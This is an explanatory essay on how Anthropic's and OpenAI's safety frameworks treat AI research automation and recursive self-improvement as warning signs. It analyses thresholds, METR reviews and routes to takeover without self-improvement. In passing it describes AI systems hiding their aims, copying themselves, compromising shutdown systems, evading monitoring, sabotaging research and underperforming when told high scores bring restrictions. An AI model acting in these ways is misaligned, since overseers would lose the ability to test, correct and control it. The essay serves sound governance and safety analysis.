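# AI research automation as a warning sign, and routes to AI takeover that need no self-improvement

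## What AI takeover, self-improvement and safety thresholds are

AI takeover is a hypothetical outcome in which AI systems gain decisive control over human affairs against human wishes, and people cannot reverse it. Experts disagree on whether it could ever happen, but several of the companies that build the most capable AI systems plan for severe risks of this kind. Their published policies treat AI systems doing AI research, or greatly speeding it up, as a warning sign. The companies chose this sign because they fear recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI and the improved systems then do the next round better or faster. Whether it is the right sign depends on what a takeover would require and how much of that only self-improvement could provide.

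### What a takeover would take

Official documents more often use the phrase "loss of control", which is broader than takeover. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, applies it to scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both cases in which people passively cede control and cases in which AI systems actively undermine it in pursuit of their own goals. Takeover is one of the active cases. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) distinguishes losing control of an AI system from losing the ability to influence the world. For example, a program that escapes its test environment and runs on a rented server is out of control, but it hasn't taken over anything. Writers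 often assume that one kind of loss leads to the other without explaining how.

The gap between those two situations is wide, and an AI system would need several things to cross it, including certain abilities. The *International AI Safety Report* lists several, including carrying out long plans despite obstacles, deceiving people, recognising a test, evading monitoring, persuading, and maintaining copies of itself. In February 2026 it judged that AI systems showed these abilities only in rudimentary form, mostly in laboratories, and that they could not work alone for long enough. The second judgement was soon out of date. By June, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the evaluation group METR had estimated that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tests could measure. An AI system also would not need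 every human ability. Jakub Pachocki (2026), writing as OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in the essay *An Alien Mind* that an AI becomes very useful or very dangerous once it surpasses people in enough areas, even if it lags in others.

Whether an AI could take over also depends on how many copies of it are running and what resources it has. A trained model is a set of files, and anyone with the files and enough chips can run many copies at once. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a model that hides its aims until it has made many copies of itself and compromised the systems designed to shut it down. Those copies would need computers, which cost money, so some companies test whether a model could spread across servers and earn its own revenue.

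Another factor is the access an AI has, most of which people grant it. The *International AI Safety Report* divides access into the importance of the systems an AI works with, the channels through which it can act, and the actions it has permission to take. A model that manages cloud computing infrastructure has opportunities that a customer service chatbot lacks, however capable the chatbot is. Commercial pressure encourages people to grant more access.

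Finally, the system's aims would have to conflict with ours. Someone could instruct an AI to undermine human control, but the more common worry is misalignment, where an AI pursues aims its developers did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report* gives an example in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Getting the coin and going to that spot had earned identical scores throughout training, so the researchers could not tell from the scores which goal the agent had learned.

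Takeover requires all of these together, though more of one might make up for less of another. For example, a thousand competent copies of an AI system may be able to do things that are beyond a single brilliant copy. The sceptics whom the *International AI Safety Report* cites doubt that particular requirements will be met. Some think AI systems will never develop the necessary abilities, and others think monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Their opponents consider outcomes as bad as human extinction plausible.

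### Recursive self-improvement, from 1965 to now

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines than people can, and the resulting explosion would leave human intelligence far behind. Good expected this to happen before 2000. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Many quotations drop this condition, but Connolly, Althaus and Skipper print it in full in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*.

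The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), breaks the argument for an intelligence explosion into steps. People build a human-level AI, they or the AI then create one more intelligent than any human, and a chain of successors raises intelligence far beyond that. The last step rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the assumption that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a designer that is 10% better always produces a successor that is 10% better again, the gains compound without end. But if a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, every generation improves on the last and the total improvement is still only about 21%. An explosion therefore requires both machines that build better machines and returns that don't diminish too quickly.

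Good pictured one machine designing another. The present version looks more like a company's research department handing more and more of its tasks to AI agents, which are language models connected to software that lets them run commands, read the results and decide what to do next. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the work of building a better model as thinking of a change, writing tests that measure whether it helps, building the infrastructure to try it at scale, catching bugs and misaligned behaviour during training, and adding the successful changes to the main training run. A failure at any step can hold up the rest. If agents did all of this, and the resulting model became the next, better agent, the self-improvement loop would be complete.

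The self-improvement loop has not closed yet. Anthropic says its staff once wrote all the code, then used snippets from chatbots, and now use agents that run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. It says Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but large gaps remain in choosing which goals to pursue. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had a system it calls an automated research intern, which can complete well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge which results to follow up. The company aims to have a full automated researcher by March 2028, and Pachocki has a "strong expectation" that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement.

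People use the term "self-improvement" loosely. Anthropic reserves it for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. Fortune (2026) allows a little human intervention. A workshop at ICLR (2026), a major machine-learning conference, extends it to agents that rewrite their own code or prompts. These definitions cover who does the work but not whether the work goes any faster, which causes much of the confusion.

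### Automation, acceleration and runaway acceleration

Research automation means that AI systems do the work of AI researchers and engineers. This does not by itself mean that research speeds up. If experiments are already waiting for scarce chips, an agent that writes experiments faster only lengthens the queue. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the parts of a process that do not speed up limit how much faster the whole can go. If AI reduces nine tenths of the work to no time and people do the remaining tenth at their old speed, the process runs at most ten times as fast. If AI takes over only half the work, it runs at most twice as fast. Anthropic ran into this limit when its agents produced so much code that human review became the bottleneck. By mid-August 2026, agents at OpenAI were working 3.1 standard workdays for every human workday, but the company cautioned that overall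 progress would probably not keep up with such figures.

Acceleration means that AI systems gain more ability per year than they used to, which is different from researchers getting more work done. Anthropic's April 2026 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy clarified that a passage about doubling the rate of progress referred to AI capabilities, not to staff productivity. Acceleration can also have causes other than automation. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any month since tracking began in January 2025, but the company's computing power had also grown a great deal, so AI agents can't be credited with the whole rise.

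Runaway acceleration also requires each speed-up to cause another, larger one. Chalmers quotes an early illustration by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which computing speed doubles with every two years of design work and the designers are AI systems that run on the computers they design. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Chalmers notes that physics would stop the real process at some point. If a company's AI tools instead double the pace of research once, with no gain left over to speed up the tools again, research continues at twice the old pace. This is not runaway acceleration, though it might still be very dangerous.

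Anthropic thinks the evidence points to a future in which AI development is largely automated and efficiency gains compound, while people still choose directions and judge results. It considers full self-improvement a plausible further step, and a stall in progress possible but unlikely.

### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which AI capabilities call for which precautions. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework in September of that year. METR's survey, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), counted twelve companies that had a framework by December 2025.

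Safety thresholds are conditional. If a model has a certain capability, the company must have a certain safeguard. Holden Karnofsky, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2024), calls a capability a "tripwire" if it could pose serious catastrophic risks and so triggers strong, possibly costly precautions. His example in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) is a model that could spread expertise in weapons of mass destruction. Training the model to refuse such requests is one safeguard, but anyone who obtains the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) can undo that training, so the company must also guard against theft. Developers of harmless models avoid the expense of these safeguards, which is a large part of why companies like the conditional form.

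A company starts with a threat model, a plausible account of how an AI system could lead to catastrophe. It uses this to describe a threshold, a level of capability or acceleration that calls for a stated response once reached. Staff and sometimes outsiders then test each new model for signs that it has reached the threshold. The response may be tighter security, limits on release or, in eight of the twelve frameworks METR examined, a halt to development under certain conditions. Governments have begun to write this approach into law. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that covers how they define and assess their thresholds. The European Union's code of practice asks its signatories to define at least one risk tier that the model has not yet reached.

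Safety thresholds depend on the tests used to check them. The *International AI Safety Report* found that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and that in some experiments they scored lower than usual after being told that a high score would bring restrictions. It also found few outside checks on whether companies follow their safety frameworks.

### Why companies watch for research automation

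Most thresholds describe a harm directly, such as help with a biological weapon. A research threshold is defined by how far AI automates or speeds up AI research, which does not directly harm anyone. Six of the twelve frameworks in METR's survey nevertheless have a research threshold, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

The main reason is that faster research leaves less time to prepare. Suppose a company needs a year to build defences against some dangerous capability and expects, at the present pace, to see it coming two years ahead. If research becomes four times as fast, the notice shrinks to six months. Models then reach every other threshold in the framework early too, before its safeguards are ready. Anthropic is also concerned that rare misalignment in today's models could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent while people understand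 it less. It also expects the skills of an automated AI researcher to transfer to the rest of science, presumably including the dangerous parts.

Automated researchers can also work on safety, which OpenAI gives as one of its reasons for building them. The disagreement is over whether safety research would speed up as much as everything else, and there are reasons to doubt it. Pachocki writes that current training methods generally improve abilities that are easy to measure faster than those that are hard to measure. How a model will behave in situations unlike its training is among the hardest things in the field to measure. OpenAI itself states that it cannot assume safety will keep pace.

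### Takeover without self-improvement

A research threshold makes sense as a guard against running out of time, but as a guard against takeover it assumes that AI won't become capable of takeover before it speeds up AI research. Chalmers separates a capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming skill, from the capacities people care about, such as the capacity to take over the world. Self-improvement raises the capacities people care about only to the extent that they are correlated with the self-amplifying one, which is the one research thresholds measure. If the capacity for takeover can grow while AI research proceeds at its ordinary pace, the warning may come after a sufficiently dangerous system already exists, or it may never come.

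At least three routes to AI takeover would need no self-improvement. In mass copying, very many instances of one trained model run at once, and their combined labour gives them an advantage that no single instance has. A capability overhang is an ability that existing chips, models or methods already allow but nobody has yet worked out how to use, so it can appear suddenly when someone does. In a superhuman release, a company deploys, internally or publicly, a system that ordinary training has already made better than people at the skills needed for takeover.

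## Anthropic's threshold for automated research

The first version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had no threshold for automated research. Its warning sign for autonomous AI was the ability to replicate and adapt without help. In October 2024, Anthropic made that ability only a trigger for further testing and added a threshold for AI systems that can significantly advance AI development. According to the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company feared that such systems might improve AI faster than it could evaluate the risks.

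Anthropic has since revised the threshold four times. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and was still current in November, when the company told prospective investors that it had met the threshold.

### From two levels to one

In March 2025 Anthropic split the threshold in two. A model would reach the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. It would reach AI R&D-5 if it could dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", which is roughly the growth of effective compute (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it). The main worry at the lower level was that AI systems doing research inside the company might sabotage it. Once a model reached AI R&D-4, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" that identified the most pressing risks from misaligned models and explained how it had dealt with them.

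On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower level, AI R&D-4, but added that confidently ruling it out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than the company would like. Anthropic still published a report on the model's sabotage risks, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. The report gave the public much of what Anthropic would have had to provide if the model had reached AI R&D-4.

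Two weeks later, Anthropic dropped the lower threshold, AI R&D-4, just as its models were approaching it. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) was a complete rewrite with a single research threshold, a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. Anthropic had previously used this as its measure for AI R&D-5. Anthropic concedes in its current policy that earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter precautions might be sensible, but it has not added any.

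The rewrite also changed what each threshold requires. Earlier versions set out AI Safety Levels, which were lists of controls Anthropic had to have in place before training or releasing a model with certain capabilities. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic now considers fixed lists of controls for future models "overly rigid". The policy instead states what a developer should be able to argue convincingly, for example that nobody could steal the model and use it to cause a catastrophe. Most of these standards are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow them on its own.

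Anthropic's main reason is that the overall risk depends on every developer. If it paused while others went ahead, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledges in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had come to see the policy as a commitment Anthropic could not back out of. He points out that the company could always revise it, and that Anthropic had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if rivals did not make similar ones.

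The most detailed outside assessment is *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. They object that dropping the implied promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They argue that a pause would have been a costly and credible signal of danger, and that a report that admits to high risk but justifies going ahead will not get the same reaction. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They add that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

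They nevertheless came to see the rewrite more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic likely to pause, and the old policy had an escape clause for cases where competitors lacked equivalent safeguards. A company also has a motive to deny reaching a threshold that triggers burdensome requirements. That problem was especially serious for AI R&D-4, because so much of the evidence was a matter of judgement. But the same problem could also have been a reason to keep the lower level and attach less burdensome precautions to it. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic no longer commits to the affirmative case, though its regular risk reports may contain some of the same analysis.

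### The two tests

Under version 3.4, Anthropic will consider the threshold met if either of two conditions holds. One is that its models could fully replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. If the research staff cost $1 billion a year, models that could do all their work for $4 billion would qualify, but models that cost $10 billion would not.

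This test is all or nothing, so a model that could do 95% of the work would fail it, even though by Amdahl's law research could then go up to twenty times as fast. The alternative test can catch such a case because it is based on the pace of progress. Anthropic must observe or expect AI capabilities overall to improve at double the normal rate. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, rather than more staff, more chips or a general rise in productivity, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate progress even more if it continues.

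In Anthropic's example of the doubling, computing power grows threefold in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. Progress at double the rate would fit two such years into one, multiplying effective compute by 9 × 9 = 81. Eighteenfold growth would fall far short of double the rate, because each year's growth multiplies the last.

If computing power in the example still grows only threefold, algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one. Doubling overall progress through better algorithms alone therefore requires algorithms to improve three times as fast.

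Researchers would have to speed up even more than that. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, estimates by how much. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from algorithmic progress two to three times as fast as normal. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of chips for experiments does not change, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour:

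pace of discovery ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

If labour and chips matter equally, doubling the speed of research takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so AI has to help more and more just to maintain the new pace. Cotra roughly estimates that AI would now need to multiply researchers' labour by about ten. Anthropic staff informally report a factor of about twelve from internal models. Cotra stresses that her figure is very uncertain, and it depends heavily on the assumption that labour and chips matter equally.

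By this reasoning, even a large rise in staff output does not necessarily mean that progress has doubled. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025.

Anthropic has twice changed the baseline against which it measures a doubling in the rate of progress. The February version used the rate in 2018–2024. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect in April, used the rate the company would expect if AI were not contributing significantly to research. The July revision kept that baseline and also requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest rate Anthropic has seen without significant help from AI, sustained over at least three generations of models.

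The addition excludes a case in which AI merely offsets a slowdown. Suppose effective compute has been growing ninefold a year, but good ideas become harder to find, and growth would fall to threefold without AI. AI tools keep it at ninefold. Since 9 is 3 × 3, progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI, which satisfies the April comparison. It doesn't satisfy the new one, which requires progress twice as fast as before, or 81-fold (9 × 9) growth a year.

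Anthropic excludes this case because it gives no particular reason to expect runaway acceleration. If other causes keep slowing progress as much as AI speeds it up, progress may continue at its old pace. The exclusion makes sense for a threshold meant to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement". But half of all progress in this example depends on AI, so misaligned models would have many chances to influence how their successors are built. Neither research test would necessarily detect this, though Anthropic has a separate threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings.

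Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and its three wordings in under five months support this. Nobody can observe how fast AI would be improving if researchers had no AI tools. It is easier to compare the current pace with the pace before AI contributed much, but that period gets more distant every month, and the company's staff and computing power have changed a great deal since.

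Anthropic's threshold covers AI that automates or dramatically accelerates research in any field where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power, such as energy, robotics and weapons. For now, Anthropic tests only AI research, because this probably suits the strengths of current models, is easier to assess and could hasten all the other dangers. A model that transformed weapons research before AI research would be a problem for this approach, though Anthropic evidently thinks that order is less likely.

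### What happens when a model crosses it

Crossing the threshold calls for precautions that Anthropic says it will take regardless of what its competitors do. It plans to record all critical AI development work in central logs and use AI to search the logs for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. It also plans ambitious research on protecting its models from the best-resourced attackers, and systematic checks for misalignment that include examining the models' internal workings. Finally, it aims to find more weaknesses in its safeguards through its own tests than outside bounty hunters find. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company reached this last goal on October 6, 2026, for its safeguards against biological weapons.

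Crossing the threshold can also lead to outside review. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on the dangers of its models, including some it uses only internally. At least one independent reviewer must assess a report if it covers a model that has crossed the research threshold and the public version omits too much for readers to judge its conclusions. Reviewers see everything except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons. They must have no financial interest in the company, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which also elects a majority of its board, must approve them. Anthropic asks for their public comments within 30 days. However, the company itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold and whether the omissions are serious enough to require review.

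Anthropic also promises to delay development and deployment if necessary in two situations. In the first, it has a model past the threshold, or is about to have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind. Anthropic must then at least match their overall precautions before going ahead.

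Neither promise is likely to constrain Anthropic much in a close race. To tell whether either situation applies, Anthropic would need to know a good deal about models that its rivals keep secret, and it concedes that it often won't have enough information. If several companies are equally advanced and some are careless, neither promise requires a delay. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other circumstances too, but it does not commit to one.

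Anthropic recommends much stricter standards for the whole industry. Any developer past the threshold should be able to argue that even a leading state could not steal its models and use them to cause a catastrophe. Even the developer's chief executive should be unable to misuse them in this way. The developer should also be able to show that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own, while treating its evidence with suspicion, since AI systems may have produced or manipulated much of it. Anthropic thinks safety would require these standards at this point, but has said that it may go ahead without meeting them.

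### How Anthropic has judged its models

In the policy's first year, Anthropic tested for autonomy with tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Recent models can handle much longer tasks, so passing these tests is no longer much evidence that a model could replace a research department. Anthropic now relies more on its staff's opinions and on measurements of how fast its models are improving.

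Anthropic's first Risk Report, in February 2026, concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR reviewed the argument with access to some unpublished material. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) argued that Anthropic had not adequately supported this conclusion. METR criticised the survey of Anthropic's staff, in which the company had miscounted an answer, and thought Anthropic had paid too little attention to the possibility that research might accelerate dramatically before AI could automate all of it. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response.

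Staff surveys are appealing because the people who use a model every day know what it can and can't do. But respondents have handed over only parts of their jobs to the model, so they have to imagine handing over a whole one. They also work for the company whose conclusion depends on their answers.

By the second Risk Report, in August, the argument had shifted to the pace of progress. The report covered Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Model 2 appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, and that Anthropic had no plans to release it or to slow development broadly. The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) stated that AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two.

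The unpublished version was less definite than the published one. It gave a central estimate of just under two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true overall figure exceeded two. METR read both versions and calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

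In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low. But the evaluators thought it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by then, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not.

Meanwhile, Anthropic had released another model, Claude Mythos 5.1. In the model's *System Card* (2026), dated September 1, the company judged it well below Anthropic's human researchers and engineers in ability. The company also found that the model's effect on the pace of research was in line with existing trends, and METR's own tests were consistent with this. This finding is less reassuring because the trend itself is close to the threshold. A series of models could together double the pace of research even if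 each one stayed on trend.

Anthropic tracks the trend with an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. If the score rises twice as much in a year as it used to, capabilities are improving about twice as fast on this measure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on this index and on extensive private data. According to Cotra's summary, it found that capabilities at Anthropic improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous twelve months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the estimate's range as about 1.3 to 3 times and reports that METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

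Cotra concludes that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Much of her case rests on METR's view that AI is now the main reason the faster pace continues, but Anthropic redacted the evidence for that view. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold anything that could help other developers go faster. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether automation caused the doubling, which is the most important part of the test. Even the full data would not settle whether the true figure is above or below 2, because the measurement could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

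### The threshold met, on expectation

Anthropic made its decision public through the documents for its stock market listing. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares three versions. In the first, on October 26, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2 it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

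A day earlier, Anthropic had published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. The company did not think this model had met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain, and it did not think the model was close to replacing all its researchers. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, because the policy allows the company to act on a doubling it expects. Benchmark scores lag behind the research that produces them, so a company that waited for them to show a doubling would act too late. Mowshowitz (2026) criticizes the system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, accusing Anthropic of gaslighting its readers about the risks of automated research.

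A decision based on expectations is harder for outsiders to check than one based on measurements. Anthropic has not said which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects, or when. It also kept METR from publishing some material, including forecasts for future models.

The practical effect is also unclear. The rules on outside review and delay apply to models that have crossed the threshold, but the announcement was about the company's rate of progress. If Anthropic expects to build such a model imminently, its promise to delay could apply, but only if it also has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The company has said it is still evaluating the implications and will publish more.

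Williams and Freund's point about incentives now looks stronger. Under the old policy, Anthropic found it increasingly hard to rule out AI R&D-4 but never declared that a model had reached it. Under the new one, it declared the more demanding threshold met within nine months, before it thought any single model had crossed it. The declaration may well have been easier to make because it had fewer consequences. The drawback is that it did not oblige Anthropic to stop or slow down.

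Williams and Freund also complained that Anthropic would be assessing itself. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* has since proposed regularly publishing figures on how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's agents and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to have independent evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

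## OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement

Anthropic's single research threshold is a doubling in the pace of progress. OpenAI has two levels, the lower probably well short of a doubling and the upper probably far beyond it. Both come from the version of OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, published on April 15, 2025. OpenAI's post *Path to Astra* still linked to that version on September 1, 2026.

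OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability under the framework: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Its concern is severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each category has a High level, for models that make existing dangers significantly worse, and a Critical level, for models that create a kind of danger with no ready precedent.

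OpenAI used to treat self-improvement as part of a broader category called model autonomy. In 2025 it made self-improvement a separate category because a rapid acceleration could be hard to track and cause irreversible harm, and because self-improvement needed different tests. The rest of the old category, including a model's ability to survive and replicate without help, became a subject for further research and has no High or Critical level.

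### The High and Critical levels

A model reaches the High threshold if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. A model could meet this threshold without being able to do an engineer's whole job, if it did some parts fast enough to make up for the parts it couldn't do.

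OpenAI doesn't say how much faster research would go with such assistants, but the formula Cotra used for Anthropic gives a rough idea. If each assistant were worth as much as the researcher it helps, the company's research labour would double. With no extra chips, the pace of discovery would then rise by a factor of the square root of two, or about 41%. OpenAI treats High as an early warning that self-improvement may be starting to accelerate. It says that by then it needs to have made significant progress on the safety research and security that Critical will require.

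A model reaches Critical if it is capable of recursive self-improvement, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research. Either of two indicators is enough. The leading indicator, meant to give early notice, is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is a model that causes a generation's worth of improvement in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains this pace for several months. OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from o1 to o3, two of its earlier reasoning models. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the shortened time, so a generation in 2024 would have taken about 20 weeks.

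Unlike Anthropic's comparison, OpenAI's fixed 2024 baseline doesn't require an estimate of how fast research would be going today if nobody used AI. But the lagging indicator doesn't specify how much of the speed-up the model itself must cause. OpenAI has far more chips than it had in 2024, and these would have shortened the time between generations even if its researchers had written all their code by hand.

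### What OpenAI must do at each level

For a model with High self-improvement capability, the only specific requirement is that OpenAI have security controls that meet its High standard, which protect the model's weights and the infrastructure used to develop it. High cybersecurity capability requires the same controls, plus safeguards against misuse before external release and against misalignment before large-scale internal use. The difference is surprising, because a model that does research inside the company is well placed to sabotage it. The framework partly covers this risk elsewhere, where it says OpenAI may require a report on safeguards against misalignment if a model is High in any category and can also carry out long series of harmful actions without direction.

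If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework also requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, so specifying them is not enough to resume work. OpenAI lists examples of possible safeguards but does not say which would be enough for a Critical model.

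This gap matters most for self-improvement. The danger OpenAI describes is that new capabilities and risks appear faster than its staff can identify and deal with them, until people may lose control of the AI system itself. Better security and monitoring help against theft and sabotage, but they don't give the staff more time. Slowing the research down is the obvious remedy, but OpenAI sets no limit on how fast it can go.

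The company also decides for itself whether its safeguards are good enough. A group of internal safety leaders makes recommendations, senior management accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board provides oversight. OpenAI writes in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. This exception is poorly suited to research automation because it concerns systems that a rival has released, and a rival that automated its research might well keep the model to itself.

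### How late the lagging indicator comes

The main objection to the lagging indicator is that the company makes too much progress before the condition is met. At five times the 2024 pace, each month of research produces five months of progress at the old pace. OpenAI does not say how many months "several" is. If it means seven, the company will have made 35 months of progress, almost three years' worth, by the time it has to halt. At four weeks a generation, it will have gone through seven generations of models. Even three months would be enough for 15 months of progress.

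*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an essay from May 2026, makes this objection first. Its author assumes six months, which gives 30 months of progress, and rounds that up to about three years. The calculation is generous to OpenAI in another respect, because it assumes that research jumps from normal speed to five times normal and stays there. If the pace instead climbs steadily from one to five times normal over a year, it averages three, and the company makes 36 months of progress before the seven months at five times normal speed begin. The total is then 71 months of progress, nearly six years' worth, in 19 months. The author expects the pace to keep rising to 10 or 20 times normal, which would make the total higher still.

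The critic also points out that Anthropic chose a factor of two. A factor of five is much harder to reach. In Anthropic's example of ninefold growth a year, fitting five years into one means multiplying effective compute by 9⁵, or 3¹⁰. If computing power still supplies only a factor of three, algorithms must supply 3⁹, which is nine normal years of algorithmic progress in one. By Cotra's square-root rule, that would take 81 times the usual research labour, compared with nine times for Anthropic's doubling. These figures depend on the assumptions behind them, and OpenAI does not measure generations in effective compute. Still, a company could automate much of its research without meeting this condition.

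OpenAI's best defence is that the lagging indicator is a backstop. If a superhuman research agent appears first, the company must halt then, without waiting for several months of rapid progress. The critic dismisses the leading indicator too, on the grounds that it's too late to act once an AI is already better at research than the best people. I would not dismiss it so quickly

A shortage of chips for experiments could hold progress to two or three times its old pace even after a superhuman research agent existed. The leading indicator would then apply long before the lagging one, but this helps only if OpenAI can recognise such an agent when it has one.

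### Undefined terms and outside checks

OpenAI gives no benchmark or method for recognising one. The critic finds the same problem throughout the Critical level, where OpenAI doesn't define a generational improvement or explain how to tell whether two improvements are equivalent. The step from o1 to o3 is an example, but nobody can say exactly which later step is the same size.

Some uncertainty would remain even with better definitions. The critic cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that methods for pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, double in efficiency every 4.5 to 14.3 months (95% confidence interval). That threefold range would not by itself hide a fivefold acceleration, but the critic adds that recent leaps have come from later stages of training, where measurements are even less precise.

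The third complaint is that OpenAI evaluates its own models for self-improvement. The system card for GPT-5.5, an earlier model, reports that outside organisations contributed to the biology and cybersecurity evaluations, and that another tested whether the model deliberately underperformed. According to the critic, self-improvement was the only tracked category with no outside evaluator.

The essay proposes that an independent body make the decision, and that OpenAI halt when a model's METR time horizon passes two months. A model with a two-month time horizon completes half the time tasks that take a skilled person two months, which is roughly how long a good researcher needs to write a paper that a leading machine-learning conference will accept. The critic concedes that the number is somewhat arbitrary and cares more about having a concrete commitment in advance.

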